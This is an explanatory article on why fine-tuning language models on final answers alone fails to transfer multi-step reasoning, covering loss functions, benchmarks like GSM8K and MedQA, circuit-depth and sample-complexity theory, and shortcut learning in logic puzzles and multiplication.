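# Why supervised fine-tuning on final answers alone fails to transfer multi-step reasoning in language models

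## What is answer-only fine-tuning, and what counts as transfer?

Answer-only fine-tuning means training a language model further on questions and their final answers, with no working in between. The model usually gets better at new questions of the same sort, but its ability to work through longer or harder problems, or problems from another field, mostly stays the same and sometimes drops. The most likely reason is that a final answer carries very little information about the procedure behind it. Training on answers alone reinforces any rule that connects question to answer, including rules that hold only for the training questions, and gives the model no practice at writing down the intermediate results that a long problem needs. There are exceptions, since a model can do some short multi-step tasks without writing down any steps.

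### Tokens, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Training adjusts the model so that real text becomes more probable. In practice, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it minimises the negative logarithm of this product. This quantity, called the loss, is a sum with one term per token. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Pretraining does this over an enormous body of text and produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but has not yet been trained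 to follow instructions or to reason.

The model produces each token in one forward pass, which runs its input once through all its layers. The number of layers is fixed, so a longer question gives the model more to process in parallel but no more steps in sequence. As He, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Ceiling of a Task*, the model can add sequential depth only by producing a token and feeding it back in as input. A model that writes 200 tokens before its answer has made 200 passes, each able to build on the tokens before it.

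Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on chosen pairs of prompt and target text. Lambert notes that it uses the same loss as pretraining, with a learning rate ten to a hundred times smaller. The other main change is prompt masking. The model reads the prompt, but the loss leaves out its predictions of the prompt's tokens, so what it learns to produce depends on what the target contains.

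### One problem, two targets

Here is an example of a word problem: "Four boxes hold 12 pens each, 8 pens are broken, and the rest go into packs of five. How many packs are there?"

An answer-only target is just "8", while a step-by-step target is "4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 8 = 40, 40 ÷ 5 = 8". Everything before the final 8 is a chain of thought, the term that Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* for intermediate steps, in ordinary language, that lead to an answer. Instead of training models, they put a few worked examples in the prompt, and large models then wrote steps for new problems. The position of the steps mattered. When a model with 137 billion parameters gave its reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as with no reasoning. They also noted that people train on bare answers because good worked solutions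 are more expensive to collect than question–answer pairs.

Write x for the question, y for the answer and c = (c₁, …, c_N) for the tokens of the chain. The loss for answer-only fine-tuning is

L_answer = −log p(y | x)

and the loss for step-by-step fine-tuning is

L_steps = −Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | x, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁) − log p(y | x, c)

The longer formula comes straight from the product rule. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, write the joint probability of chain and answer as the probability of each chain token given those before it, times the probability of the answer given the question and the whole chain. Taking the negative logarithm turns that product into the sum above. If the answer is several tokens long, its term is itself a sum over those tokens. For the pens problem, the training signal falls like this:

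| Piece of text | Answer-only fine-tuning | Step-by-step fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The question | model reads it, no loss | model reads it, no loss |
| 4 × 12 = 48 | absent | loss on every token |
| 48 − 8 = 40 | absent | loss on every token |
| 40 ÷ 5 = | absent | loss on every token |
| 8 | loss | loss |

Chen and colleagues' pseudocode shows that training on outcomes takes only a small change in practice. The code gives each position before the answer a placeholder label that the loss function skips. Real labels remain only on a short marker, the answer and the token that ends the text, so the model also learns the format of giving the answer at once and stopping. By contrast, *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) describes fine-tuning two small Llama 3.2 models with a loss that covers the complete output, including the reasoning, and skips only the instructions and the user's words.

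In the bottom row of the table, both methods train the model to predict the same token, 8, but from different contexts. When the steps are included, the context already ends in "40 ÷ 5 =" and the model needs to do only one division. Without them, it has to get from the question to 8 in a single forward pass, so it must multiply, subtract and divide inside its layers, or find some other way to arrive at 8.

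In this problem, the answer happens to equal the number of broken pens, so a model that copies that number also gets a perfect answer-only loss. If 3 pens were broken instead, the right answer would be 9 (45 pens in packs of five), but copying would give 3. A shortcut is a rule like this, which gives right answers on the training questions without carrying out the procedure. A large training set would soon rule out anything as crude as copying, but it may not rule out subtler shortcuts. The answer-only loss, −log p(y | x), doesn't distinguish a shortcut from the procedure as long as both give the right answer. The step-by-step loss does, at least here, because copying the 8 doesn't help predict 48 or 40. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) draws the same contrast between final answers, which give feedback only on the outcome, and supervision of the steps,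 which can help a model learn a general procedure.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts from the same question and the same label, 8. The model writes its own chain of thought and answer, and a program checks whether the answer is 8. If it is, training makes the model more likely to produce that text. The training data doesn't need to include the intermediate results, 48 and 40.

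### The benchmarks

Five sets of questions come up again and again in this research.

- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems much like the one about pens, each taking two to eight steps and each with a solution in plain language.
- MATH, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, with full solutions.
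- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination of the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), a three-hour paper of 15 questions on which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- MedQA, from Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, contains multiple-choice questions from medical board examinations, 12,723 of them in English with four options each.
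- MMLU-Pro Health is the health portion of MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, most with ten options, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built in *MMLU-Pro* to demand more reasoning than an older test called MMLU.

The usual score on all five depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer reached by a shortcut counts as much as one reached by sound reasoning. The chance that a blind guess is right ranges from one in four on MedQA to roughly one in ten on MMLU-Pro and one in a thousand on AIME.

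Format can also affect a score. Wang and colleagues' scoring procedure searches the model's output for a phrase such as "answer is (C)". If two searches fail, it picks an option at random. A model that knew the right answer but worded it oddly would lose marks, and fine-tuning could recover them by teaching it only how to phrase a reply.

The benchmarks also differ in how much reasoning they require. Jin and colleagues divide MedQA questions into those that test a single piece of knowledge, such as a symptom of schizophrenia, and those that take several steps of reasoning to choose a diagnosis or treatment for a described patient. Wang and colleagues found that writing out steps raised GPT-4o's performance on MMLU-Pro by 19% but lowered models' scores on the original MMLU. If a test mostly measures recall, a good result on it after answer-only fine-tuning is weak evidence for or against reasoning.

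A higher benchmark score can reflect a domain gain, a reasoning gain, or both. A domain gain comes from learning a subject's facts, vocabulary or answer format. A reasoning gain comes from carrying out more or better reasoning steps, and it persists on new kinds of problems.

### Transfer to what, and from where

Test questions are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, as GSM8K's test problems do for a model trained on GSM8K's training problems. They are out-of-distribution when they differ from the training data in some stated way. "Transfer" loosely means doing well on out-of-distribution questions, but researchers use the word for at least three abilities, and a model may have some of them without the others.

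One kind of transfer is to longer or harder problems of the same type. For the pens problem, this might mean a delivery with nine operations instead of three. The cleanest tests use artificial tasks whose length researchers can control. He and colleagues, for instance, give a model a string of elements from a finite group (a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third) and ask for the product of the string. They vary the length from 8 elements to 128. The rule stays the same, so a model that has learned the procedure should manage any length it has room to write out.

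A model trained on arithmetic won't learn any pharmacology from it, but it might learn a habit of breaking questions into parts, which could help with a patient's case. The label "out-of-distribution" doesn't always mean this kind of transfer to another subject. *Med-RLVR* (2025) trains on MedQA and uses MMLU-Pro Health as its out-of-distribution test. The exam is different and has more options per question, but the field is still medicine, so facts learned in training can help directly. A higher score there could come from better medical knowledge, better reasoning or both.

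Retention is whether a model keeps the reasoning it already had, so it should be measured against the same model before fine-tuning. Suppose a model used to solve the pens problem by writing 48 and then 40, but after training on a medical answer key it replies to everything with only a number or letter. Its medical score may well have gone up, but only a test outside medicine would show what it lost.

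What a model can gain or lose in training depends on where it starts. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so any procedure it learns must come from its training set. This makes such models the best ones for testing what can be learned from a given target, but they are small and their tasks are artificial.

A base model has been pretrained on many worked solutions and can often produce steps when prompted to. When fine-tuning improves its answers, some of the improvement may come from abilities it already had. Many experiments start with models that have also had some training in following instructions, or a less obvious mixture of earlier training. For example, the GPT-2 models in the main experiments of Chen and colleagues trained on full chains of thought for 11 passes through the data before the comparison with answer-only training began.

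Reasoning models could lose the most accuracy from answer-only fine-tuning because they are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. He et al. let open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters write their reasoning on AIME and on a 500-problem selection from MATH, erased it, and then asked for the answer. Accuracy fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. This gives an idea of the possible loss if fine-tuning makes a model stop writing chains, although erasing a chain is not the same as training a model not to write one.

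### A warning about the word "SFT"

Many papers that compare "SFT" with reinforcement learning never train on bare answers, which makes their results easy to misread. For example, two medical papers both find that reinforcement learning beats SFT, but their SFT data differ. *Med-RLVR* trains its SFT model on MedQA questions and answer letters, so the model can only answer directly. *MedVLThinker* uses reasoning traces written by another model. Missing steps might therefore explain the weaker SFT result in *Med-RLVR*, but they can't explain the one in *MedVLThinker*.

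General claims about SFT need the same care. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* warns that supervised learning tends to produce "reasoning mimicry", chains that look right but are shallow and fail to generalise. That warning concerns models trained on full reasoning traces. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute the common claim that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. They find that SFT can transfer across subjects, depending on the optimisation, the data and the strength of the base model. They also train on long chains of thought, so neither paper's result can be carried over to a model whose only target for the pens problem is the number 8.

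## Can a multi-step task be learned from questions and answers alone?

A model can learn some multi-step tasks from questions and answers alone, mainly short ones and ones that reduce to counting. On other tasks, any of three obstacles can stop it. A single forward pass may have too few layers to compute the answer. The question–answer pairs may fit so many different rules that the model would need far more pairs to identify the right one. Or gradient descent (repeated small changes to the weights that lower the loss) may never find the right rule, even when a single pass could compute it and the data are sufficient to identify it.

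### What one forward pass can compute

Five balls are in a row, in the order ABCDE. Move p takes the third ball and puts it in front of the first two, which gives CABDE. Move q does the same within the last three places. Doing p and then q gives CAEBD, while doing q and then p gives EABCD, so the order of the moves matters. Combinations of these moves produce 60 different rearrangements, which form a group called A₅. The task is to read a list of n of these rearrangements and name the single one that has the same effect as doing them all in order.

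The obvious method is to write down the order of the balls after every move. A chain of thought can do this, with one forward pass per move. Grouping the moves differently doesn't change the result as long as they stay in sequence, so a circuit can work faster by combining neighbouring moves in pairs, all at the same time, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. For 128 moves this takes seven rounds. But longer lists of moves still need more rounds, while a model has a fixed number of layers.

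A clock hand is much easier to track. If each move turns the hand forward by some number of minutes, the order of the moves doesn't matter, and one wide step can add them up however long the list is.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, where the circuit may get wider as the input grows and a single gate can take a majority vote over all its inputs. In NC¹, the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate reads only two inputs. A TC⁰ circuit can compute one forward pass as long as the number of bits the model uses for each number grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The A₅ task is in NC¹ and is as hard as any problem in that class, so a fixed-depth circuit can solve it at every length only if TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class.

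When He and colleagues wrote in September 2026, their only unproved assumption was that the two classes differ, which most theorists expect. The A₅ result doesn't use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Some other hardness results did rely on that hypothesis, and they lost its support when AI systems refuted it in October 2026.

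He and colleagues turn the depth argument into a limit on accuracy. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of a given depth d and size nˢ can reach:

shallowₙ(d, s) = highest value of Pr[C(x) = y(x)] over all such circuits C

Here x is a random question of length n and y(x) is its correct answer. The definition fixes the depth and size in advance because, at any one length, a large enough circuit could store every answer. The ceiling is 1 on the clock task. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the ceiling on A₅ falls towards 1/60, the score of a random guess, as the lists get longer.

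If no shallow circuit can solve every list, then none can do noticeably better than guessing even on random lists, because any hard list can be disguised as a random one. To disguise a list, one picks random rearrangements h₀, …, hₙ and replaces each move gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ gᵢ hᵢ, where h⁻¹ undoes h. When the disguised moves are multiplied together, every h in the middle cancels with its inverse, leaving h₀⁻¹ y hₙ, from which one can recover the original answer y. If a shallow circuit did noticeably better than guessing on random lists, one could disguise any list many times, run the circuit on all the copies in parallel, and work out the true answer from the pattern of outputs. The combined circuit would still be shallow but would solve every list, which contradicts the assumption.

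The necessity theorem applies the ceiling to trained models. If a model's chain is replaced with filler text, a copy of the question or anything else unrelated to the chain's content, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. The simplest case is a model that answers straight after the question, as answer-only fine-tuning teaches it to. Neither more data nor a different training method can raise its accuracy above the ceiling, because the proof relies only on the fact that one fixed-depth computation followed by another still has fixed depth.

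He and colleagues tested this on small transformers that they trained from scratch. The models solved the A₅ task at every length up to 128 moves when the chain recorded every running product. When the chain was replaced, they scored between 1.5% and 1.9%, where guessing would score 1.7%.

He and colleagues gave the models that never had a chain more feedback than answer-only fine-tuning does, by supplying the correct running product as a label at every position in the list. A lack of feedback therefore can't explain why the model with two layers failed at 16 moves and the one with four failed at 64. A model with eight layers was 88.6% accurate at 64 moves. The longest stretch a model could follow was about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, so each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled it.

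He and colleagues also gave the A₅ task, in words, to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With its full chain, the largest got 62% right at four moves and 29% at eight. Without a chain, no model scored above 3% at any length. They did just as badly on a version of the clock task, where the ceiling is 1. Large language models have dozens of layers, so too little depth is unlikely to explain their failures on problems as short as four moves. More likely, these models had never learned to do the task in one pass.

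The same may be true of the open reasoning models that lost 52 to 82 percentage points on MATH and AIME when He and colleagues erased their chains. Without their chains, the models still solved between 13% and 33% of the MATH problems, and the largest model solved the most. Nobody knows how high a model could score on these benchmarks without a chain, and a theorem about ever longer inputs can't establish the limit for a one-paragraph question. A model trained to answer in a single pass might do better.

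Looped transformers, a newer design, do more computation in each pass by running the same block of layers several times before producing a token. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way. By He and colleagues' argument, a fixed number of loops is still a fixed depth. Looping can therefore let a model handle longer problems before it fails, but it removes the limit only if the number of loops grows with the problem.

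### How many examples it takes

Even when depth is no obstacle, the training data have to distinguish the right procedure from the others that would fit. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) sets up a framework for counting the examples this takes. It starts with a next-token rule f, which maps any string of tokens to one more token. Given a question, f produces a token, which is added to the end of the string, and f is then applied to the longer string. After T rounds, the last token is the answer and the generated tokens before it are the chain of thought. The rule is the same at every step, just as a language model uses the same weights for every token.

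The learner is given a family F of rules that contains f. It trains either on whole chains or on final answers alone, and in both cases its score depends only on its final answers to new questions from the same source.

The key measure of F is its VC dimension, the largest number of questions for which the rules in F can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. On such a set of questions, knowing some of the answers doesn't help predict the rest. In ordinary yes–no learning, a family of VC dimension d takes on the order of d/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε.

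Repeating a simple rule many times can produce far more varied behaviour. Joshi and colleagues prove that, for any D and T, there is a family of rules with VC dimension D that is very hard to learn from the answers produced after T steps. Given fewer than DT/2 question–answer pairs, any learning method will, for some rule in the family, have at least a 0.8 probability of getting at least a quarter of new questions wrong. With D = 10, the threshold is 50 pairs for 10 steps and 5,000 pairs for 1,000 steps. A learner that had seen half of the questions and tossed a coin on the rest would also get about a quarter wrong.

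Growth in proportion to T is the worst case, but many tasks are easier. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, show that almost any rate between constant and linear can occur. For any rate r(T) that never decreases and for which r(T₁ + T₂) is at most r(T₁) + r(T₂), there is a family whose final answers have a VC dimension between r(T) and 2r(T). If the chain grows from 100 tokens to 10,000, the learner needs about 100 times as many examples at a linear rate, about 10 times as many if r(T) is the square root of T, and about the same number at a constant rate. Hanneke and colleagues also prove that no measure of the usual kind, a single number like the VC dimension, can identify all the families whose rate is slower than linear.

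With the steps included in the training data, the number of examples doesn't depend on T at all. For any family with a finite VC dimension, Hanneke and colleagues show that it is at most

(c/ε) · (log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

where c depends only on the family and δ is the chance of failure that one is willing to accept. The advantage is easy to see, since a chain of 1,000 tokens contains 1,000 examples of the same rule f at work. Joshi and colleagues had already brought the dependence on T down to a logarithm. In November 2026, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, tightened the bound further. When there are only two kinds of token, their method needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, the same as learning to predict a single token. It trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote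 at each step.

These theorems don't transfer directly to fine-tuning a language model. A real model stores its weights in a finite number of bits, so the family F of rules it can represent is finite. Joshi and colleagues show that in this case (2/ε)(log |F| + log(1/δ)) examples are enough for any chain length T, even if the examples omit the intermediate steps. But for a model with a billion 16-bit weights and an error rate of 10%, the formula gives about 220 billion examples, far more than anyone would use for fine-tuning.

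The framework also differs from answer-only fine-tuning in that it lets a learner trained only on answers run its rule for T steps before answering, whereas a fine-tuned model has to answer immediately. The negative result above still applies because it covers every kind of predictor, but the positive results may be too optimistic. The positive results also concern new questions from the same source as the training data, so a model could achieve them and still fail on longer problems.

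Steps are worth more on some tasks than on others. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how much they add. Two rules are hard to tell apart if they usually produce the same chain and the same answer, so the information that separates them is

I(h₁, h₂) = −log Pr[h₁ and h₂ give the same chain and the same answer]

The CoT information of a task, I(ε), is the smallest value of this between the true rule and any rule that gets more than a fraction ε of the answers wrong. For a finite family H, it is enough to have

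(log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

examples with steps. The standard bound for answers alone has the same numerator, but divides it by ε. Since I(ε) is never smaller than ε, steps can only help here, provided that the true rule is in the family.

For example, suppose there are a million candidate rules and a 5% chance of failure is acceptable. Suppose also that any rule that gets more than 1% of answers wrong produces a different chain on at least half of the questions. Then I(ε) is at least log 2, or about 0.69, and the bound drops from about 1,700 examples to 25. A gap like this is plausible for word problems like the one about pens, where copying a number could give the right answer but not the right steps.

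Altabaa and colleagues checked the measure in simulations. One used finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a fixed set of states, and then accept or reject the string. The chain was the list of states the machine passed through. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that showing the chain would cut the number of examples needed by a factor of about 600, and the observed factor was between 100 and 1,000. Another simulation used a rule that computes each new bit from a weighted sum of the last eight bits and repeats this for 16 steps. For this rule, the predicted reduction was only sixfold, and the observed reduction was about fivefold.

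Training on intermediate steps can also hurt performance if the family of rules a learner can choose from includes some that match the answers but none that match the steps. A learner that tries to fit both may then do worse than one that ignores the steps.

### Whether training finds the rule

The counts above assume that the learner can find a rule that fits its data, but finding one may take far too long. Joshi and colleagues show that when the steps are available, the learner only has to fit f to predict each token from the tokens before it. If that is feasible for a single step, it is feasible for the whole chain, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Training on answers alone doesn't carry this guarantee, because the learner doesn't know the intermediate tokens.

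Parity is a good example because the other two obstacles are absent. Take strings of 100 random bits and a hidden set S of positions. The answer is 1 if the bits at those positions include an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A single forward pass can compute this once the weights encode S, since it only has to count. (He and colleagues make the same point about parity for models with enough numerical precision to count.)

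A small amount of data also identifies S. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, but a wrong one gives the right answer on only half of all strings. After 110 random examples, the chance that any wrong set fits them all is less than one in a thousand. A computer can then find S almost at once by solving a system of linear equations.

Gradient descent instead changes each weight according to how the average loss responds to that weight, and for parity this response contains almost no information about S. With the usual loss and a yes–no answer, the only part of a weight's gradient that depends on S is half the average of χ_S(x) · g(x). Here χ_S(x) is the answer for the string x, written as +1 for even and −1 for odd, and g(x) is how strongly the weight affects the model's output on x.

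Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so the average of their product is zero. In other words, the functions χ_S are orthogonal, like axes at right angles, and a single function g can't point strongly along all of them. The precise statement is

Σ_S (average of χ_S · g)² ≤ average of g²

The sum on the left has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, so for a typical S the useful part of the gradient is at most about 2⁻⁵⁰, or roughly 10⁻¹⁵, times the size of g. Random variation between batches of examples is vastly larger, so for most sets the gradient gives training no usable signal. Training might still succeed if S has only two or three positions, because there are far fewer sets of that size to tell apart.

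The training target can also include the running parity after each bit. If the bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and S contains positions 1, 3 and 4, the chain is 1, 1, 0, 1. If a position isn't in S, the new token equals the previous one. If it is in S, the token flips whenever the current bit is 1. Training on the chain therefore replaces one search among 2¹⁰⁰ sets with 100 separate choices between these two rules. The rules disagree on half of all strings, so a few examples are enough to tell them apart, and the gradient has a clear direction.

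Trained transformers can miss a solution in the same way. One of the groups that He and colleagues tested, A₄ × Z₅, also has 60 elements, but a fixed-depth circuit can multiply any number of them, so the ceiling on accuracy is 100%. Their models without a chain got only 25% right at 128 moves. The models had learned only the part of the product that doesn't depend on the order of the moves, which can be found by counting, and guessing the rest gives exactly that score.

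Chains with gaps failed too. When He and colleagues trained models to write only every k-th running product, accuracy stayed at chance for every chain shorter than the full one. A four-layer model can follow about 30 moves in one pass when it has the right labels, so depth probably can't explain the failures with small gaps.

Questions that link several facts fall somewhere in between. Naming the employer of someone's sister, for example, requires two facts. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions that require k facts in a row, for k from 2 to 4. The models learned to answer in a single pass, but the number of training examples they needed grew exponentially with k, and the number of layers they needed grew in proportion to k. Answer-only training may well be practical for two facts, but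 each further fact multiplies the number of training examples needed.

### What large models manage without written steps

Large language models have already learned many facts and some arithmetic, so they start from a much better position. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt tested how many dependent look-ups they can do when they have to answer immediately. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The model has to recall that the number is 43 and then recall who won in 1943. Greenblatt chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

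| Model | Two look-ups | Three look-ups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four look-ups. The Gemini figures are a little less certain because Google provides no way to turn that model's reasoning off. Greenblatt began the model's reply for it and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

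Accuracy on arithmetic also drops sharply with one more dependent step. When the models had to recall two numbers, such as an atomic number and the age at which someone died, and add them, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 about 86%. When they instead had to name the chemical element whose atomic number was the sum, their accuracy fell to 36% and 7%.

Depth doesn't seem to be the only thing limiting these models. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler after the question gave the best results, raising Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two look-ups and from 18% to 34% on three. Filler gives a model more positions to compute in, but because its content is fixed in advance, it adds no further passes that build on one another. The gain must therefore come from better use of the depth the model already had.

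Recall is another bottleneck. When Greenblatt put tables with all the necessary facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every question that needed two or three look-ups and more than 75% of those that needed four.

Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025, and newer models probably do better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reasoning without a chain of thought improves with some changes in architecture and as a base model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) falls. draganover collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and urges all leading laboratories to publish how long a task their models can complete without a chain of thought.

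Such progress is compatible with the theoretical limits, which concern how models perform as problems keep getting longer. A deep model can carry out several dependent steps in one pass, and better pretraining can help it use more of that capacity. The problem length at which it needs to write out intermediate steps therefore depends on the model as well as the task. A strong model might solve many of GSM8K's problems in a single pass.

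## What does the model learn instead of the procedure?

The model mostly learns rules that get the answer, or part of it, in a single step. Gradient descent can improve these rules from the start of training, and once they have lowered the loss, training does little to push the model toward a slower method. In multiplication, this effect is visible in individual digits of the answer. But small networks can represent the full procedure, and a different order of training, much more data, or even a space between the digits can be enough for them to learn it.

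### Why one-step features come first

Training on final answers alone strengthens every feature that tends to go with the right answer. A feature is any quantity that the model computes from the question, such as the largest number in it. If the model gives the right answer a probability of p, the loss raises that answer's score with a gradient of size 1 − p. Training strengthens all of these features because the gradient is the same however the model arrived at p.

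Features that take several steps start at a disadvantage. Suppose one feature affects the answer's score through a single weight w, while another needs two steps and affects it through the product of two weights, u · v. If the training signal stays constant, gradient descent changes w at a steady rate. It changes u at a rate proportional to v, which starts close to zero, so improving one step has little effect until the other step works. If all the weights start at 0.01 and the features predict the answer equally well, w takes about 1 unit of time to reach 1, u and v take about 4.6 units, and the three weights of a three-step feature take about 99. In real training the signal also weakens once the one-step feature predicts most answers, so the slower features may never develop.

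Experiments with real networks show the same preference. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes training several kinds of network on data with predictive features of varying simplicity. The networks relied exclusively on the simplest feature, although they could also learn the complex ones. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) studied language models on ordinary text in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*. Their models finished learning interactions among a few tokens while still improving on interactions among many. This supports the idea that models learn simple features first, but the models trained on ordinary text did eventually learn complex ones too.

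### The digits of 47 × 86

Long multiplication works from right to left. Call the digits of the first number a₀ = 7 and a₁ = 4, and those of the second b₀ = 6 and b₁ = 8. The total for column k is

tₖ = (sum of all products aᵢ · bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

The last digit of tₖ goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next column.

| Column | Products | Carry in | Total | Digit |
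|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Tens | 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The answer to 47 × 86 is 4042. Its last digit depends only on 7 × 6, a fact that a model can memorise. Its first digit is computed last, after all the carries, but the rough size of the numbers narrows it to 3 or 4, because a number in the forties times a number in the eighties lies between 3,200 and 4,361. A model that used only the 4 and the 8 would therefore guess 3, which is wrong here but right for 78 of the 100 such products.

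The middle digits have no such shortcut. The hundreds digit is 0 because 32 and a carry of 8 make 40. With a carry of 7, the total would be 39 and the digit would be 9. Calculating the carry correctly requires the other three products and the carry from the units column.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, put numbers on this difference with relative information gain:

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

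When two-digit numbers are multiplied, the last digits of the two numbers determine the last digit of the product, and their first digits remove 79% of the uncertainty (entropy) about its first digit. No pair of input digits removes more than 11% of the uncertainty about a middle digit. The GPT models tested got the first and last digits right far more often than the whole product.

A model can therefore look competent when scored on individual digits. If it always gets the first and last digits of a four-digit product right and guesses the other two at random, it will get 55% of the digits right but only 1% of the products.

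### Logic puzzles from two generators

The clearest early demonstration of a shortcut comes from *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022). Zhang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model that reads a text and outputs a label, on logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave some facts about Alice (she is kind, she is tired) and some rules (if kind and tired, then quiet), and asked whether another statement about her followed. Puzzles used 5 to 30 adjectives and took up to six steps to solve. They trained the model only on the final answer, "true" or "false".

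BERT has enough layers to solve puzzles of up to ten steps. Zhang and colleagues showed this by setting a BERT model's weights by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one step of reasoning, and the model solved every puzzle of that length or shorter.

They then generated training puzzles in two ways. In the rule-first method, they picked facts and rules at random and worked out which statements follow. In the label-first method, they chose at random which statements are true and then picked facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any puzzle, and correct reasoning is the same for both. Each training run used a set of 560,000 puzzles.

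| Trained on | Tested on | No steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Training on both kinds of puzzle together didn't solve the problem. That model scored 95.6% on six-step puzzles drawn from the same mixture as its training data, but 55.2% when the researchers slightly changed the label-first method of generating them. Random guessing would score 50%.

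Zhang and colleagues also identified the number of rules in the puzzle as one of the features involved. An extra rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so puzzles with many rules more often have the answer "true". The answer was "true" for about half of the rule-first puzzles with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. The researchers built a new training set in which the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, at least up to 80 rules. The original model scored 88.3% on six-step puzzles from the new set, down from 95.5%, so it had been using the count. A model trained on the new set scored 68.1% on six-step label-first puzzles, up from 57.3%.

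That is still a poor score, which suggests that other such features remained. Removing them all is impractical because they predict the answer more strongly in combination. Of the rule-first puzzles with 15 facts, 91% were true, and of those that also had exactly 58 rules of a certain average length, 99% were true. Balancing that last group by discarding some would require generating at least 56 times as many puzzles.

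### Inside a model that fails at multiplication

Dziri and colleagues ran a similar test on a much larger model, fine-tuning GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication questions with only the final answers. The questions covered almost every problem up to a certain size. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of the same sizes, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. They continued one run for 420,000 steps, at a cost of $50,000, and saw no improvement on the larger problems.

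This result is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the logic puzzle results, because larger problems also need more computation. GPT-3 failed on larger problems even when Dziri and colleagues trained it to write out its steps, so missing steps can't be the whole explanation. Their best evidence for pattern matching is that when models wrote out their calculations, correct answers tended to rely on partial calculations that were common in the training data. In one set of four-digit by two-digit problems, 82% of the correct answers came after written steps that contained at least one mistake. But the researchers couldn't inspect GPT-3's internal activations, so they couldn't check how it had produced those answers.

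Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained their own models, so they could examine the internal computations. They used a two-layer transformer and 80,800 multiplication problems with four-digit numbers, writing the digits in reverse so that the units came first. Trained only on answers, the model got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the complete products. Training for 60 passes over the data instead of 13 didn't help, and neither did using 12 layers.

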